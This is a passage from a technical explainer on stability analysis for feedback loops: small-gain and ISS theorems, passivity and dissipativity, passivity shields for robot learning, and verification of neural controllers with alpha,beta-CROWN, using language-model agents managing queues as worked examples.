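An agent might correct a misspelt file name as soon as a tool returns an error, but never recover from working in the wrong database. A single number describes this agent's gain poorly because it has to cover the errors the agent handles worst. An ISS gain is a function of error size, so it can set a different limit for each size.

Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994), in *Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications*, start with two systems that satisfy ISS bounds, each treating the other's output as an input. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the gain functions along these two links. The loop is ISS if an error that goes round it returns smaller, for every size s above zero:

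γ₂( γ₁(s) ) < s, with a margin

The margin requires that there be two functions ρ₁ and ρ₂ of class K∞ such that the condition still holds when each link's output is raised from z to z + ρ(z). That is, ĝ₂(ĝ₁(s)) ≤ s, where ĝ₁(s) = γ₁(s) + ρ₁(γ₁(s)) and ĝ₂ is defined in the same way. Gains of 0.8 and 0.9 easily meet this requirement, since raising both by 10 percent gives a loop gain of 0.87, which is below 1.

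Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example that shows why the margin is needed:

x₁' = −x₁ + x₂ (1 − e^(−x₂)) + u

x₂' = −x₂ + x₁ (1 − e^(−x₁)) + u

For non-negative signals, each system has the gain function s(1 − e^(−s)), which is always below s, so every error shrinks as it goes around the loop. But at s = 10, it shrinks by only 0.00045 on each link, so a constant input of 0.00045 makes up the loss and holds both states at 10. Holding them at 20 takes an input of only 0.00000004. Because ever smaller inputs can sustain ever larger states, the loop is not ISS. Dashkovskiy and colleagues also note that the margin is unnecessary if each system's bound is the largest of its terms instead of their sum.

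Suppose the composed gain is s². An error of 0.9 can return as at most 0.81, then 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03. An error of 1.1 may return as 1.21, then 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21. This is a simple model of an agent that corrects small errors but not large ones. Jiang and colleagues show that local asymptotic stability still follows if the condition holds only for small s, meaning that errors that start small enough stay small and die out. With a margin of 10 percent on each link, the condition holds here for errors up to 0.83. If this agent were tested only with errors of 0.5, every error would die out, but the tests would not show what happens to errors of 2.

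Steady disturbances reduce the safe range. If each round adds 0.2 to the worst case, the error goes from s to s² + 0.2. Starting from zero, it settles at 0.28, but any error above 0.72 now grows. If each round adds 0.3, there is no safe range left. An error that starts at zero reaches only 0.55 over the first five rounds, and the increases are small enough that the loop could easily be mistaken for one that is levelling off. The error passes 1 on the tenth round and then grows rapidly.

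Conversely, an agent that catches glaring mistakes but overlooks subtle ones might have a composed gain of √s. An error of 100 would then shrink to 10, 3.2 and 1.8, while one of 0.01 could grow to 0.1 and 0.32, with both approaching 1. For loops in which the condition holds only above some size, the theorem of Jiang and colleagues gives practical stability, which is the ISS bound plus a constant that does not decay. *A Region-Dependent Gain Condition for Asymptotic Stability* (2015) handles certain loops to which the ordinary theorem does not apply by checking the gain condition separately in a region around the resting point and in a region away from it.

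### Networks, cycles and chains

With more than two systems, the gains form a matrix Γ. The entry in row i and column j is the gain from system j to system i, or zero if system i does not read system j's output. Let s be the list of error sizes, one for each system, and d the list of outside disturbances and offsets. The two inequalities of the basic theorem become

s ≤ Γ s + d

entry by entry. If the spectral radius of Γ is below 1, the powers of Γ shrink to zero, and inserting the inequality into itself repeatedly gives

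s ≤ (I + Γ + Γ² + Γ³ + …) d = (I − Γ)⁻¹ d

Here I is the identity matrix. Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that any network of ISS systems with linear gains is ISS under this condition, in both continuous and discrete time. For two systems the spectral radius is √(γ₁₂ γ₂₁), so the condition reduces to the familiar γ₁₂ γ₂₁ < 1. Gains of 0.8 and 0.9, for example, give a spectral radius of √0.72, or about 0.85, which satisfies the condition.

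For linear systems, one can calculate suitable entries. If a disturbance in a system decays at least as fast as M e^(−λt), the gain from a neighbour is at most M/λ times the strength of the connection, so doubling λ halves this bound. For language-model agents, the entries would have to come from experiments.

Errors can grow in a network of agents even if the product of the gains around every cycle is below 1. Suppose three agents each read the reports of the other two, with a gain of 0.6 on every link. The gain is 0.36 around each loop of two agents and 0.216 around a loop of all three. But each agent adds up the errors from its two sources, so if all three start with an error of 1, each can have an error of 1.2 after one round and 1.44 after two. The spectral radius of the gain matrix is 1.2. With gains of 0.4 it is 0.8, and the network amplifies a disturbance common to all three agents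 by a factor of at most five. If each agent's error depended only on the larger of the two errors it read, gains of 0.6 would be safe, and it would be enough to check that the product of the gains around every cycle is below 1.

When the gains are functions, there is no spectral radius to calculate, so Dashkovskiy and colleagues use a different condition. For every list of error sizes that are not all zero, at least one system must get back less than its own error, again with a margin. No combination of errors can then sustain itself in all the systems at once.

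In a chain without cycles, each agent reads only from agents earlier in the chain. Numbering the agents in order puts all non-zero entries of Γ below the diagonal, so every eigenvalue is zero and the spectral radius is 0, the smallest possible value. A chain of ISS systems is therefore ISS whatever its gains.

A chain of agents can still amplify errors severely. Suppose five agents pass a report along four links, each with a gain of 2. An error of 1 in the first agent's work can become 2, 4, 8 and finally 16. If every later agent also adds an error of 1, the last report may be wrong by 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. With ten agents, the first agent's error alone can reach 512. The spectral radius is still zero because it describes growth over endlessly repeated rounds, and in a chain an error passes each agent only once.

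If the first agent also reads the fifth agent's report, the chain becomes a cycle. With a gain of only 0.05 on this return link, the loop gain is 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. The network remains stable, but a disturbance at the first agent can now reach the fifth 80 times as large, up from 16. The spectral radius is 0.96, the fifth root of 0.8. If the return link's gain rises to 0.0625, the loop gain reaches 1 and the small-gain condition no longer guarantees stability. A user who occasionally pastes the final report into the next request could create such a link without realizing that it is part of the system.

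### Stable loops that fail the test

The small-gain condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The agent that orders 1.2 workers per 100 jobs fails this condition but still removes nearly all the excess in a minute, because its actions oppose the error. Passivity, the third standard test, can certify that such loops are stable at any gain.

Sometimes a different division of the loop is enough. In the original backlog, where clients resubmit jobs, the queue has no finite gain. A team can put the queue and the rule with K = 0.3 together in one half, and everything that the agent does differently from the rule in the other. If δ is the number of workers beyond what the rule requires, the first half is

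e(t+1) = 0.8 e(t) − 100 δ(t)

and its gain is 100/0.2 = 500 jobs per worker. The loop is stable as long as the agent's departures from the rule stay below one worker per 500 jobs of excess, with some margin. This covers any K between 0.1 and 0.5, even one that changes from minute to minute. Dividing the loop at K = 1.1 is better still. There the gain is only 100 jobs per worker, and the tolerance covers K from 0.1 to 2.1, the full range in which a fixed K is stable. An agent with K = 1.1 whose readings are a minute late can depart from the rule by 2.2 workers per 100 jobs, against a tolerance of 1, so the theorem does not cover it. Its errors do in fact grow, as the earlier calculation with delayed readings showed.

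The small-gain test can be far too cautious for systems with many variables. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (Chen, Ghai and colleagues, 2021) considers a controller that has to learn an unknown linear system while an adversary adds departures from linearity. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for departures up to about the reciprocal of the loop's gain, and for such controllers that gain must grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The paper gives an algorithm that provably keeps the gain finite under departures of up to 1/(12√d) of the state's size for d variables, or 1/120 for a hundred variables, assuming that the controller can act on every variable directly. This is well beyond the small-gain limit, but the paper's bound on the gain is also exponential in d, so the loop may still greatly amplify outside disturbances.

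In *Online Feedback Equilibrium Seeking*, Belgioioso, Liao-McPherson and colleagues (2022) connect an optimisation algorithm to a physical plant, such as a building's heating. They show that the loop has a local form of practical ISS, with its constant term, if the plant and the algorithm are each robustly stable and the optimisation problem is well behaved. This result doesn't require a small-gain condition, but if one also holds, they prove a sharper form of ISS.

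### An environment known only by its gain

Sometimes a team can learn only an upper bound on the environment's gain, for example when its agent has to work with tools that other people will write next year. The small-gain condition can then become necessary.

Khong and van der Schaft (2018), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, consider a known linear system G in feedback with an environment known only to have gain at most α. They prove that a single finite bound on the loop's gain holds for every such environment if and only if the gain of G is below 1/α. They measure a signal by its energy, the sum of its squares over time, instead of its largest value.

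If the environments have gains up to 0.9, the limit on the agent's gain is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An agent with a gain of 1.2 exceeds this limit, so no guarantee can cover all these environments. The queue in which clients give up is harmless, but another of these environments returns 0.9 times each action one step later, with the sign that reinforces it. According to *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems* (Cyrus and Lessard, 2021), the worst case for a linear system can always take this form, a fixed gain followed by a delay. The team must reduce the agent's gain below 1.11 or learn something else about the environment, such as the direction in which it responds.

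The proof shows where linearity matters. If one bound covers every permitted environment, a result called the S-procedure lossless theorem supplies a number μ such that, for every input signal u of finite energy,

‖u‖² + ‖Gu‖² ≤ μ ( ‖u‖² − α² ‖Gu‖² )

For any non-zero u the left side is positive, so the bracket on the right must be positive too, and ‖Gu‖ is less than ‖u‖/α. The S-procedure requires that signals satisfying the known system's equations still satisfy them when added together, scaled or delayed. Linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time meet this requirement. Khong and van der Schaft also allow some change over time, by placing such a system between two invertible linear systems with a gain of 1. The environment may be nonlinear.

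A language-model agent is not linear, so their theorem does not prove that such an agent needs a small gain. Shamma's *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* (1991) obtains conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for nonlinear systems. As Cyrus and Lessard explain, Shamma's result requires fading memory, which makes it possible to approximate the system's response with that of a linear system. Fading memory roughly means that old inputs gradually lose their influence. An agent that writes a false statement into its notes and consults them indefinitely may not have fading memory.

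Cyrus and Lessard remove the linearity assumption in a more abstract setting, where signals need not be functions of time. The worst-case environment they construct would generally have to respond to actions before the agent takes them. No real environment can do that, so the result does not show that a nonlinear agent with too large a gain will meet an environment that destabilises it.

The converse also depends on how much freedom the environment has. If the team knows the environment has no memory, the small-gain condition is again sufficient but not necessary. For example, a currency converter that applies a fixed rate has no memory, so an agent that uses only this tool could be safe with a gain above the limit. If the agent can also write to a database and read its own entries back, the environment has memory, and the team can no longer use the lack of memory to rule out the delayed,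 reinforcing response.

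## Passivity

Passivity, unlike the small-gain test, considers whether a loop's responses oppose its errors. The idea comes from electrical circuits. A circuit of resistors, capacitors and coils can store energy and turn some of it into heat, but it never gives out more than it initially stored plus what it has received. Passivity theory applies the same limit to other systems, even where the "energy" has no physical meaning.

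### Storage and supply

Take a system with state x, input u and output y, where u and y have the same number of components. The supply is their product u·y, which multiplies matching components and adds the results. If u is a voltage and y the current it drives, the supply is electrical power. Borja and Ortega (2026), in *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, call the system passive if it has a storage function S(x), never negative, such that

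S(x(t)) ≤ S(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵗ u·y dτ

for every input and every time t. Since S cannot fall below zero, nothing connected to the system can ever extract more than the initial S(x(0)). When S is smooth, the condition becomes S' ≤ u·y.

For the system x' = −x + u with output y = x, the function S = x²/2 works, because

S' = x(−x + u) = uy − y²

This system satisfies the passivity inequality S' ≤ uy with a margin of y². A system is output strictly passive if S' ≤ uy − εy² for some positive ε, and input strictly passive if S' ≤ uy − δu² for some positive δ.

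A rule without memory, such as y = 5u, is passive with storage S = 0, because its supply uy = 5u² is never negative. So is any rule whose output never has the opposite sign to its input. An agent that adds ten workers as soon as its reading exceeds the target is therefore passive, although it has no finite gain without an offset.

### Two passive systems in a loop

In negative feedback, the second system's output is subtracted from the first system's input. With outside signals v₁ and v₂, the connections are

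u₁ = v₁ − y₂

u₂ = v₂ + y₁

Adding the two systems' inequalities gives

S₁' + S₂' ≤ u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = (v₁ − y₂)y₁ + (v₂ + y₁)y₂ = v₁y₁ + v₂y₂

The y₁y₂ terms cancel because each system receives what the other gives out through the connection. The loop is therefore passive, with storage S₁ + S₂. If the outside signals are zero, the total storage never rises, whatever the gains of the two systems. If the sign is wrong, so that u₁ = v₁ + y₂, a term 2y₁y₂ remains and the proof fails.

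Storage that never rises may stay constant instead of falling. For example, the systems x₁' = u₁ and x₂' = u₂, each with its state as its output, are both passive. Connected in negative feedback, they become x₁' = −x₂ and x₂' = x₁, and the state circles the origin forever while the total storage, (x₁² + x₂²)/2, stays constant.

Convergence requires some dissipation. If the first system is x₁' = −x₁ + u₁ instead, the total storage falls at the rate x₁². It stops falling only while x₁ is zero, and x₁ can stay at zero only if x₂ is zero too, so both states converge to zero. Borja and Ortega give the general condition, called detectability, which requires the state to approach its resting point whenever the output stays at zero. The storage function must also have its strict minimum there.

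Strictness also limits the effect of disturbances. If the first system is output strictly passive with constant ε and the second is passive, the gain from v₁ to y₁ is at most 1/ε, with signals measured by their energy. This bound holds however large the second system's gain is.

### Excess, shortage and other kinds of supply

A system that is not passive can still be part of a stable loop if its partner dissipates enough. Suppose that each system satisfies

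Sᵢ' ≤ uᵢyᵢ − δᵢuᵢ² − εᵢyᵢ²

where a positive δ or ε is an excess of passivity and a negative one is a shortage. Without outside signals, u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁, so

S₁' + S₂' ≤ −(ε₁ + δ₂)y₁² − (ε₂ + δ₁)y₂²

The loop's storage decreases as long as both sums in brackets are positive. An excess of passivity at the second system's input can therefore compensate for a shortage at the first system's output, because the two are the same signal.

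The backlog with impatient clients has such a shortage. In continuous time its error obeys e' = 0.1e + u, so S = e²/2 gives S' = ue + 0.1e², and ε₁ = −0.1. An agent that removes Ke jobs a minute has a supply of Ku₂². Nearly all of this can be assigned to δ₂, leaving a small positive amount for ε₂. The loop is then stable for every K above 0.1, the value at which errors stopped growing in the original example.

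*Passivity Compensation* (Su, Khong and Su, 2025) examines how far excess passivity can offset a shortage in a network of systems meant to reach a common output. Among the systems themselves, excess can compensate for a shortage in only one. In a line of three, for example, the shortage of the middle system may be at most half the excess of each neighbour. If two or more systems have a shortage, the links between systems must compensate, and a weak link has more excess than a strong one. In a simulation with noise, five systems that all lacked passivity still came close to agreement because their links were weak enough.

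Dissipativity generalises passivity by allowing another function s(u, y) as the supply. *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates* (2026) states the condition for systems that work in steps:

V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ s(u(t), y(t))

With s = γ²u² − y², the condition means that the system's gain is at most γ. Input-to-state stability fits the same form if the output is the state and s = σ(|u|) − α(|x|).

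Khong, Chen and Lanzon (2024) note that dissipativity unifies the small-gain and passivity results. To derive the small-gain condition, take two systems with gains γ₁ and γ₂, and add c times the second system's storage to the first's. The total changes by at most

−(1 − cγ₂²)y₁² − (c − γ₁²)y₂²

It decreases if c lies between γ₁² and 1/γ₂², and such a c exists exactly when γ₁γ₂ < 1. The sign of the connection doesn't matter, because every signal appears squared.

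### A fast controller and a slow one

Let the plant be x' = −x + u and the controller u = −5x. Starting from zero, the plant's state approaches 1 under a constant input of 1, and no input bounded by 1 can push it further, so the plant has gain 1. The controller has gain 5. The loop gain is therefore 5, above the small-gain limit of 1, but the loop obeys x' = −6x, so an error shrinks to about 0.25% of its size in one second. Passivity explains this stability, because the plant is output strictly passive and the controller, apart from the minus sign that makes the feedback negative, is the passive rule y = 5u. If the controller were u = 5x, the gains would be the same but the loop would obey x' = 4x, and errors would grow.

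Now let the controller read the state only every h seconds and hold its output in between. Over one interval the plant moves from x to e^(−h)x + (1 − e^(−h))u, and with u = −5x the state at the next reading is

x(t+h) = (6e^(−h) − 5) x(t)

With h = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.43, and with h = 0.3 it is −0.56, so the state overshoots but the error still shrinks. The multiplier reaches −1 when e^(−h) = 2/3, so the loop is stable only for h below ln 1.5, or about 0.41 seconds. At h = 0.5 an error of 1 becomes −1.36, then 1.85, then −2.52.

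The controller is no longer passive when its output is held between readings. After the state crosses zero, the controller keeps pushing in the direction that was right at the last reading, which adds energy until the next one. According to *Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics* (Zhang, Wang and Forni, 2026), holding the output creates a shortage of passivity proportional to the sampling period. The plant's own losses can make up for this shortage only if it is small.

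For a general controller u = −Kx with K above 1, the limit on h is ln((K + 1)/(K − 1)), which is 1.1 seconds for K = 2 and 0.1 seconds for K = 20. There is no limit for K up to 1. Holding an output does not increase its largest value, so a loop that passes the small-gain test still passes it however rarely the controller acts. An agent that acts too slowly can therefore lose the passivity guarantee, but it keeps the small-gain guarantee if its gain is low enough.

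Language models are slow by this standard. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe them as supervisors that adjust a fast controller every few seconds or minutes. The controller holds each setting until the next successful call, so a failed call lengthens the hold. In the example above with h = 0.3, one missed update doubles the interval to 0.6 seconds and makes the multiplier −1.71, so the error grows during that interval instead of shrinking.

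### An environment known only to be passive

A robot may touch walls, tools and people that its designers have never modelled, but most inanimate objects are passive. Khong and van der Schaft consider a system that is the sum of a linear, time-invariant part and a passive linear part. They prove that one finite bound on its response holds for every passive environment if and only if the system is output strictly passive.

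Their example is a moving mass, m v' = −dv + u, with velocity v as its output, which is output strictly passive when the damping d is positive. If d is slightly negative, contact with a spring that loses almost no energy produces growing oscillations. With a lossier spring, these oscillations might not appear in testing. For linear systems, a designer who knows only that the environment is passive therefore needs a strictly passive agent. Neither this result nor their small-gain result extends to language-model agents, whose environments are often not passive anyway.

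### What a text-based agent would need

The inputs and outputs of a passive system come in matching pairs. An agent's may not match, since it may read a 2,000-word log and write a ten-word command. A team could use an embedding, which represents a text as a list of numbers, to give both the same length. Their inner product would still mean little, because there is no obvious sense in which the command "restart the server" points with or against an error message. The small-gain test requires only a measure of size, whereas passivity also depends on which outputs oppose which inputs. Rotating the coordinates of the outputs leaves every size and gain unchanged but can change an inner product from 1 to −1.

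The storage function is another obstacle. Suppose an agent keeps using a false address it has saved, even though every later reading contradicts it. If each contradiction counts as a negative product of input and output, it extracts stored energy from the agent, and an endless series of them would extract more than any finite storage holds.

The designer must also know the sign of the feedback. Adding workers shortens a queue, but retrying a failed request may help if the server lost one message and do harm if the server is already overloaded.

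As of December 2026, no published work appears to give a storage function and supply rate for an agent that reads and writes text. Du and Chan call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the central open problem for language models in control loops. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) analyzes stability with Lyapunov functions, but acknowledges that its assumptions may be hard to verify for language models.

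The task is easier with numbers. For an agent that manages a queue, the harness could reject any order to remove workers when there is an excess of jobs, or to add them when there is a shortfall, so the output never has the wrong sign. In the earlier queue, where half of any excess leaves each minute, this check and a cap of 3.3 workers per 100 jobs make every error shrink if the readings are correct. Knowing the sign thus allows a cap about three times the small-gain limit of 1.11, even if the model responds differently every minute.

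### Passivity layers for robots

For robots, the natural supply is force times velocity, which is mechanical power. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) use this supply to limit a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Their robot arm must find its way out of a maze by touch alone. The policy receives the hand's position and the forces on it, and chooses where to move and how stiffly the arm should hold its course.

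The arm behaves like a spring, so raising its stiffness while it is stretched adds energy. For example, an increase from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre at a stretch of 3 centimetres adds about 0.3 joules. A layer between the policy and the motors subtracts this energy from an "energy tank", a running total with a budget of 6 joules in the deployment tests. If an increase would take more energy than the tank has left, the layer leaves the stiffness unchanged. It also limits the rate at which energy leaves the tank to 0.5 watts.

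In simulation, a policy trained without energy limits escaped the maze in all 100 episodes when no limits applied. Under the limits but without the layer, the same policy consistently exceeded the permitted rate. With the layer, neither this policy nor those trained with energy limits broke an energy limit. This follows from the design, because the layer enforces the same limits that the test checks. With training alone, policies given a 4-joule budget still exceeded it in 26 of 300 test episodes, though they used energy more sparingly, which leaves more of the budget for a longer task.

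On a real robot arm, three policies trained with energy limits each succeeded in all three trials using the layer. The policy trained without limits failed one of its three trials because it pressed too hard at a turn. Three trials per policy are too few to estimate failure rates reliably.

A controller can also be passive by construction. Zhang, Wang and Forni fit controllers to one to three minutes of recorded robot motion. Each controller computes its output from a few hundred recent errors and their accumulated sum, and the fitting procedure considers only weights that keep the controller passive. The new controllers reduced tracking error by up to 74.5 percent compared with a tuned PID controller, the industrial standard, which combines the error with its sum and its rate of change. After a change to a simpler load and retraining, however, PID was 3 percent better.

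Without the passivity constraint, their controller, fitted to a demanding target response, produced growing oscillations until the robot's speed limits stopped it. The passive version stayed stable, but even it needs to act often enough. In the joint tests it ran 200 times a second inside a loop that ran 1,000 times a second, so the robot used each output five times. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) trains neural controllers together with learned dissipativity conditions.

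The work closest to language-model agents concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), such a model proposes how stiff, damped and heavy the robot's arm should feel during contact, and a shield adjusts every proposal to satisfy a passivity condition and an energy budget. In 1,000 tests with deliberately bad proposals, the shielded settings never violated the condition, while 50.5 percent of the unadjusted settings did.

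The guarantee covers the robot's physical contact with its environment but not its reading of instructions, so a robot that misreads them can insert the wrong plug without violating passivity. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, the shielded system succeeded 31.8 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for a conventional controller with an energy tank. Cao and colleagues also point out that passivity limits energy exchange rather than peak force, so their system monitors force separately.

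*LocoPilot* (2026), a system for steering a robot remotely, offers a similarly limited guarantee. It limits the energy that force feedback can send into the operator's hand but doesn't cover the robot at the other end. Some systems have no such layer between model and robot. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), the general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra chooses target positions for robot arms. A fixed geometric calculation converts these into joint commands but doesn't guarantee that the robot will execute them safely.

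### Learning rules and games

Passivity also applies to learning when the choices and their rewards are numbers. *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma, 2025) treats a learning rule and a game as two systems in a loop. The rule's input p lists the current payoff of each option, and its output x lists the probability of choosing each one. The game returns new payoffs based on these probabilities. Multiplying each option's payoff by its probability and adding the results gives the average reward.

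The regret of a rule is the total reward it gives up compared with some fixed mixture x̄ of the options. Suppose the rule is passive with input p and output x − x̄. Then

S(T) − S(0) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ p·(x − x̄) dt

The integral equals minus the regret, and S(T) is at least zero, so the regret never exceeds S(0), however long the game lasts. One such rule is replicator dynamics, which raises the probability of options whose payoff is above the current average.

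The game determines the sign of the feedback. In a contractive game, shifting probability towards some options never raises their payoffs relative to the options it leaves, much as a road gets slower when more drivers choose it. If every such shift strictly lowers their relative payoffs, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by switching. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that every rule with finite regret in their sense converges to this equilibrium from any starting point.

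Several well-known rules do not satisfy this form of passivity. For example, when one option has payoff sin t and another has a constant payoff of 0.5, Smith dynamics gets an average payoff of 0.453, less than it would get by always choosing the second option. Smith dynamics does satisfy δ-passivity, a version that replaces payoffs and probabilities with their rates of change, and this also gives convergence in strictly contractive games. However, *Robust Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Finite-Population Games* (2025) notes that such guarantees assume an arbitrarily large population of players.

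Late information can remove the regret guarantee, just as holding the output removed the plant's stability. Abdelraouf and colleagues feed replicator dynamics a smoothed signal that lags behind the true payoffs. When two options have payoffs sin t and −sin t, always choosing the same one gives a long-run average payoff of zero. Replicator dynamics with the lagged signal average −0.106 because they keep favouring an option after its payoff has begun to fall, so their regret grows without limit.

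## Proving that a neural controller is stable

After training, a neural network that balances a pendulum or steers a car is a long formula with fixed weights, so a computer can check whether it meets a stability condition. Simulation gives weaker evidence because even if ten thousand simulated runs converge, a run from a state between the tested ones may still diverge.

The methods a designer can use to prove stability depend on what the designer knows about the plant, the system under control. A small-gain proof needs only an upper bound on the plant's gain and another on the network's gain. A designer who knows the plant's equations can look for a Lyapunov function. A dissipativity proof uses an inequality that the plant satisfies for every input, whichever controller supplies it.

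### Bounding the gain of a network

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants and passes the results through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and adding constants doesn't change that distance. The matrix W can increase it by at most a factor of ‖W‖, its spectral norm, which is the most that W stretches any vector. The Lipschitz constant L of a three-layer network therefore satisfies

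L ≤ ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖

Three layers of norm 2 give a bound of 8, and ten such layers give 1,024.

The true gain may be far smaller than this bound, because different layers may amplify different signals. Suppose a network carries two signals. Its first layer multiplies them by 2 and 0.1, its second by 0.1 and 2, and its third by 2 and 0.1. Every layer has norm 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. But the network multiplies the first signal by at most 0.4 and the second by at most 0.02, so its gain is 0.4. In the earlier queue, where half of any excess leaves each minute, the small-gain limit for the agent was 1.11 workers per hundred jobs. A controller with a gain of 0.4 meets that limit, but a designer who knows only the bound of 8 can't prove it.

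Spectral normalisation lowers the bound by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplying it by a chosen target. Three layers with a target of 1.035 keep the product of their norms below 1.11. However, doing this to the example network after training would cut its actual gain from 0.4 to about 0.055, and the controller would hardly react to the queue. Applying the limit during training works better because the layers can adapt to it. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization* (2020) described two ways of using the technique. The first kept the loop's gain below 1, as the small-gain theorem requires, but a limit this strict could leave the controller too weak to perform well. The second used normalisation only to make a separate, local stability test easier to pass, and it performed better.

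A tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant has to use more than the norms of the weight matrices. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. But its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Let d₁ and d₂ be the slopes of the two ReLU units, each between 0 and 1. The slope of the network is d₁ − d₂, which never exceeds 1 in size. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can use such limits on the slopes in larger networks. But these methods usually scale poorly, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that checks properties of neural networks.

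The program, usually written α,β-CROWN, can also bound a network's derivatives over a limited range of inputs, and this local bound is often much lower than a global one. The activation function tanh, for example, has slope 1 at zero but at most about 0.07 for inputs between 2 and 3. A local bound is enough if the network's inputs never leave the range. In the earlier queue, with gains of 0.8 and 0.9 and reading errors of at most 100 jobs, every reading stayed within 357 jobs of the target. Each new backlog depends only on earlier actions, so if the queue starts on target, a network whose gain is at most 0.8 for readings in that range will never receive a reading outside it.

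Some architectures guarantee a gain limit whatever values training gives to the weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a network G in which half the layers rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. The layers in between change distances by factors that the design keeps within fixed limits. Multiplying these limits gives two numbers μ and ν for the whole network:

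μ |x − x̂| ≤ |G(x) − G(x̂)| ≤ ν |x − x̂|

Here ν is the gain limit. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use such networks to build Lyapunov functions, with ordinary ReLU networks as controllers.

A designer can use a gain bound without knowing the plant's equations. But the plant's gain must be finite, and an upright pendulum's is not, because it falls over without control. A controller that always outputs zero would satisfy any gain limit but let the pendulum fall. The usual remedy is to stabilise the plant with a simple linear rule and let the network only add to that rule's output. In the original backlog, where impatient clients resubmit jobs, the rule with K = 0.3 allowed departures from its output of up to one worker per 500 jobs. A three-layer network that supplies only these departures would need layer norms of about 0.58.

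### The Lyapunov condition as one function

A Lyapunov proof can use the direction of the controller's response as well as its size. Let f be the plant and π the controller, so that the loop moves from state x to g(x) = f(x, π(x)). For a candidate Lyapunov function V, define

D(x) = (1 − κ) V(x) − V(g(x))

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the share of V that every step must remove. The loop meets the decrease condition wherever D(x) ≥ 0.

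V can also be a neural network, trained together with the controller. It must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the designer can define V so that this always holds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the network G above to set V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|², which always lies between μ²|x|²/2 and ν²|x|²/2, so only the decrease condition needs checking.

D is a single function from states to numbers, built from the plant, the controller and two copies of V. α,β-CROWN represents D as a graph of elementary operations such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs, and computes a lower bound on D over a box, meaning a range for each state variable.

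For the loop g(x) = 0.8x with V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1, D(x) = 0.9|x| − 0.8|x|. On the box from 1 to 2, the crudest method bounds each term separately. The first term is at least 0.9 and the second at most 1.6, which shows only that D ≥ −0.7. α,β-CROWN instead keeps each term as a linear expression in x, so the two terms partly cancel, leaving 0.1x, which is at least 0.1 on this box.

ReLU is not linear when its input can have either sign, so the program encloses it between two lines. If the input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

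αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The program works backwards from the output, replacing each operation with one of its two lines, until it has a linear lower bound on D in terms of the state. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so the last step is simple arithmetic.

The lines can be loose. On the box from −1 to 3, |x| is the sum of two ReLUs whose inputs can have either sign. D is never below zero, but even the best choice of α proves only that D ≥ −1.2. This is inconclusive, so the program splits the box at 1. On the half from 1 to 3, it again finds D = 0.1x, which is at least 0.1, so that half is finished. On the half from −1 to 1, the bound improves to −0.8 but is still negative, so this half needs another split.

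With several state variables, the program can split the longest side of the box or the side along which the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before computing any bounds, the program searches for a counterexample by starting from many states and moving each one in the direction that lowers D. One state with a negative D refutes the candidate. If the search finds nothing, the program computes bounds and splits boxes until it has covered the whole region, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

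### From a decreasing function to a region of attraction

Even if V decreases from every state in a box, the next state may lie outside the box, where nobody has checked anything. The designer therefore looks for a level ρ such that every state x in the box B meets one of two conditions:

- D(x) ≥ 0 and g(x) is in B, or
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

If this holds, the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ is part of the region of attraction. A state x in this set can't meet the second condition, so it meets the first. The next state is therefore in B, and its V is at most (1 − κ)V(x), which is below ρ, so it is in the set too. The same argument applies at every later step. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the state converges to the target.

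The second condition exempts states that the designer doesn't claim to control. Without it, one bad corner of the box would defeat the proof.

A certified region is usually smaller than the true one. In the backlog loop with at most twenty workers, every excess below 10,000 jobs eventually disappears. With V(e) = e² and κ = 0.1, the decrease condition holds only up to an excess of about 6,600 jobs, because the queue shrinks too slowly beyond that. The certified region is larger if the designer accepts slower convergence, and with κ = 0.01 it extends to about 9,500 jobs.

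In continuous time, the rate of change of V, which is the dot product of its gradient and the plant's velocity, must be negative. The velocity must also point inwards wherever the claimed region touches the edge of the box. α,β-CROWN adds the operations that compute the gradient to the computation graph. These operations introduce many products of two varying quantities, which are hard to bound tightly with linear functions.

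### The gap around the equilibrium

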